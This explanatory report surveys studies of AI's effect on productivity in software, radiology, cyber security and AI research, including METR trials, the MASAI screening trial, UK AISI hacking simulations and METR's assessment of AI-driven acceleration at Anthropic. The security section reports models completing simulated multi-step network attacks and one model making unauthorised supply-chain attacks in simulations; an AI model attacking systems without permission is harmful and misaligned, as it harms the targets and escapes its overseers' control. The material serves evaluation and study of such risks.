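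METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will find no benefit.

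Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made people more selective too. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but has only weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and designs in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.

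Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they rely on people to judge their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

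### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (patches submitted for review) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

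The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, if a new user's output rises by 50% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36.

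The main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. Its size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods are too strict because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI.

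People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to reach the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But more and larger changes aren't necessarily more valuable, and the company's records don't show what the added code achieved.

The gain was also uneven, as Michels and colleagues' conjecture predicts. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

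Code review came under strain because the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company handled the extra work mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

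Reviewing code can therefore take up the time saved in writing it, or a company can keep the saving by reviewing less, at the risk of letting more faults through. Developers at this company reversed about the same share of changes as before and didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But those measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to modify in two years.

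Pull requests labelled as AI-written received less scrutiny overall, but took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of review, although a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

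Public projects often lack human review too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular repositories, and 61% had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

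### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain beyond merged changes toward finished products, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed.

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request usually contains several commits. A release is a version of the software that the developer publishes. The last column is the sum of the other three.

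| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by a programmer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by about 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These totals combine effects that the researchers estimated separately, so they don't describe a single group of developers who adopted all three kinds of tool. The total for releases leaves out agents working alone, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits would be 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

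People might adopt a tool just when they become busier, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products that don't involve AI. They found no lasting change in commits after people bought a paid GitHub subscription, and a lasting rise of 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if this bias caused the whole Docker rise, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% rise with supervised agents.

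The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. In one study, He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits first fell and levelled off, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice. If so, at least part of the rise in the models' coding ability reached people's daily work within months.

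### Why most of the gain disappears

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by *A* and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the model's parameters to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, a 54% rise in files changed. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives a 30% rise in commits, and three more steps give a 9% rise in releases. The measured increases were 51% for files changed, 36% for commits and 10% for releases.

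If *A* is infinitely large, *A*⁻³ is zero, and the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by 59% but releases by only 9.4%, barely more than the 9.1% it predicts for autocomplete. Once code is plentiful, releases depend on how fast people can combine, check and publish it. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than the formula predicts from extra code alone, probably because they also helped with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

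The model is a simplification, and its close fit to the autocomplete results is unsurprising because the researchers used those results to set it up. Part of the shrinkage may also come from AI's tendency to write wordier code, which makes a 741% rise in lines changed exaggerate how much more work the code does. That objection applies much less to the shrinkage from commits to releases.

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores, though a product still needs users after its release. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose sharply, and the number of new Android apps recovered modestly from a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

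In the three stores with usage data, total use of the new products in their first three months was no higher than for earlier groups. Use was measured by downloads for Android and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues take this rising share as evidence that the extra apps aren't finding users, but the number of apps that find users may still have grown. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with that many ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. A new app can also be useful by replacing a worse one, even if total use doesn't increase.

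Some of the new apps may be poor because their makers built them quickly and spent too little time testing and improving them. Others may be good but hard to find among so many. People also have limited time for apps, so even a large increase in good ones might not raise total use much. The store data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract an audience.

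### Image recognition in breast-cancer screening

Medicine offers a better measure of useful output than a count of apps. In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI software could safely replace part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either double reading or AI-supported screening.

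For the AI group, a specialised model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the number of interval cancers in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

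| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, also matter because a system could find more cancers at screening and still miss the fast-growing ones that women discover themselves a few months later. These were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse.

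Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never become dangerous. The trial wasn't designed to show whether AI support saves lives. It also tested only one product in one part of Sweden, and counted readings rather than the time they took. Still, its random assignment and large size make it stronger evidence of a practical gain than any of the coding studies.

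### Why hospitals still need radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group in Toronto had built AlexNet, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected neural networks to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still compete for radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, up 55% since 2016. According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year, and radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

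Interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also help decide which scan a patient needs, supervise the staff who take it, and discuss the results with surgeons and other doctors. Some take tissue samples or carry out treatments guided by live images. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals spent about 36% of their time interpreting images.

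If software did all of that interpretation instantly, the other 64% of the work would remain, and the same staff could handle at most 1.56 times as many patients (1 / 0.64). If it cut reading time by 44%, the percentage by which the number of readings fell in MASAI, they could handle about 1.19 times as many. Doctors who specialise in screening spend more of their time on images, so they could gain more.

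Software can't yet do all the work of interpreting scans either. Many products look for one condition or a few, whereas a radiologist reading a chest scan for pneumonia is also expected to notice a tumour or a broken rib. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

When software saves time, people may use that time to meet extra demand. Mousa points out that when hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists worked faster and doctors ordered more scans. Patients may benefit from that even if hospitals employ just as many radiologists, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of what image recognition has achieved.

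### When slow adoption is evidence about ability

Some delays have little to do with what the software can do. MASAI's first participants joined in April 2021, but the researchers had to follow each woman for two years to count interval cancers, and they published those results in January 2026. A screening service that waited for the results would have gone years without software that already worked, but waiting would have been reasonable because the service couldn't have known in advance that it worked.

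Firms also take time to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A paper by He and colleagues compares its results with what happened when firms bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s. Those computers raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked and trained their staff. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas at first found no sign of AI in national productivity statistics, but by March 2026 saw early signs in newly revised figures. These figures also reflect many other changes in the economy, so they can't show how much of a rise is due to AI.

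A small gain is better evidence that a tool has limited ability when people already use it for the job in question. The programmers in METR's first trial had the best tools of early 2025 and were free to ignore them, yet they took longer than they did without AI. Slow adoption can't explain that result, so either the tools were not reliable enough for those projects or the programmers misjudged when to use them. When ten of the same programmers tried newer tools later that year, they appeared to be faster with AI, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

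## What can the systems now do in security and in AI research?

Most of the gain in coding that Demirer and colleagues measured never reached finished software. In computer security and AI research, code can have an effect more directly. A program can break into a network without having any customers, and a single weakness in popular software can endanger everyone who runs it. A better training method produces better models, which can then help with the next round of research. People in both fields work largely by writing and running code, so the two fields are the most direct test of whether better coding makes AI systems more powerful.

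### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises that each test a specific skill. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later, completed them 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports later averages on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

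A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The table shows how often models completed each attack from start to finish.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
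|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later results | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, first results | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, chance could explain much of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both had a 45% success rate, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about one comparison in four. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, so it probably was better. AISI points out that capability can jump like this without a new model release.

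A small gain in reliability can also greatly increase how often a model completes an attack this long. If all 32 steps had to succeed and each was equally reliable, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to complete 60%. In practice the link is weaker, because a model can often retry a failed step.

The simulations start when an attacker first gets access to the network. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. The results show that models can carry out a long attack on an unguarded network, but not how well they would do against a well-defended one. The results may also understate what the models could do with more tokens, since The Decoder reports that performance in the first round of tests was still rising with the number used.

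Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI considers its estimates of progress in hacking consistent with METR's for software engineering. METR's figure is a doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or roughly sevenfold growth each year. Similar growth would be expected if better coding were driving better hacking, but the two skills could also improve together without one helping the other.

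These tests came before GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra scored only two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index, so a model can get much better at hacking while its score on ordinary coding tests barely changes. But FrontierCyber may have had more room for improvement, and it showed the largest gain of the three sets of tests that Irregular ran.

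Skill at hacking is more dangerous when a model uses it without permission. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their targets through software or services the targets rely on. The result isn't a clean measure of ability because it also depends on the model's tendency to act without permission. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also mentions several high-profile real-world hacking incidents earlier in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents.

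### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

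METR had unusually good access to the company. According to the passages thezvi quotes, it saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and data on how much the company used its own agents, and it conducted about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

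The result depends on the choice of comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, says that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. The first is that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If a company's score now rises by 20 points a year and the index showed it rising by 10 before, its pace appears to have doubled, but if the true earlier figure was 14, the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

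Most tasks in the index also have answers that are easy to check. Progress on work with no clear goal may have sped up less, and METR found in its November update that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of it. Nobody can check this guess by comparing Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use AI. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

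Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

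### Anthropic's lower figure

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold in its public risk report in August. According to thezvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the September report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5.

These statements don't necessarily contradict METR's, because Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's headline figure is about how much faster the models are improving for any reason. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, which is below two. METR's estimate also covers models that Anthropic finished after the August report.

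METR still disagreed with Anthropic, concluding that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

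The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set thresholds at which it treats AI-driven research as a greater risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From more code to more progress

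Other measures of AI's effect at Anthropic give much larger numbers.

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times | working without AI |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times | before October 2025 |

The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls about Anthropic's best internal model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

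The growth in code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used it to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and each result needs a fixed amount of code, making coding instant would only double the researcher's results and code. Code grew eightfold, so researchers may be using more code for each result, for instance by running more experiments, or the additional code may be less useful.

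Every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good per line as before and no wordier. That assumption is doubtful, since AI tends to write wordier code. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

If Kwa is right, a researcher's output has still grown much less than the amount of code. Progress in the models could grow even less, because testing ideas for improving them also takes computing power. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that the gain in finished software was smaller than the gain in code, although Anthropic seems to have kept far more of its gain.

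OpenAI has published less about how much its models speed up model development. In July 2026, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page document on the model's testing doesn't mention this contribution, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

### Research without a supervisor

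Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

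Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1.

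The agents handled the engineering much better than the researchers' collaborators had expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing system folder and fixed the problem.

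The agents were much worse at choosing what to investigate. They started with ideas similar to the authors' own but rejected them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

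Software reviewers also warned the agents about many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later criticised, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents needed to rethink the project, but instead they narrowed their claims and added caveats. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

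Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A rejection alone would be weak evidence, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. But these scores were far below the bar for acceptance, and the authors were confident in them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, though newer models may do better.

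### What coding explains and what it doesn't

These results fit with METR's because Anthropic's researchers don't hand over whole projects to AI. They told METR that it speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. A researcher can decide which idea to test and when to drop it, while the model writes the code and runs the experiment. Coding ability probably explains much of that speed-up, but it is a much smaller part of what an agent needs to do research alone.

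Hacking depends less on this kind of judgement, at least in AISI's simulations, because the goal is definite and an agent can usually tell whether a step has worked. The research agent had the same advantages when it repaired its crashed machines, but it got no error message when it drew a broad conclusion from too little data.

Judgement may also be trainable. If software reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as rewards, just as they use tests to train models to code. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers are good enough, because both papers the software reviewed were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would give the same software both strong and weak papers.

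How far AI can speed up its own development also depends on how much of the work needs original ideas. Some of it involves improving a known measure, such as the time it takes to train a model. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents outperformed human experts at such tasks. If most progress comes from this kind of work, it could keep accelerating even if agents remain poor at choosing research questions. If progress depends on a few unusual ideas, how quickly people find them will limit the pace.

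METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the current speed-up will continue as people make fewer of the choices, which neither METR's report nor the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues can establish. Anthropic's records might show how much of its recent progress came from original ideas and how much from many small improvements, but the company chose not to publish exactly what is driving the acceleration.
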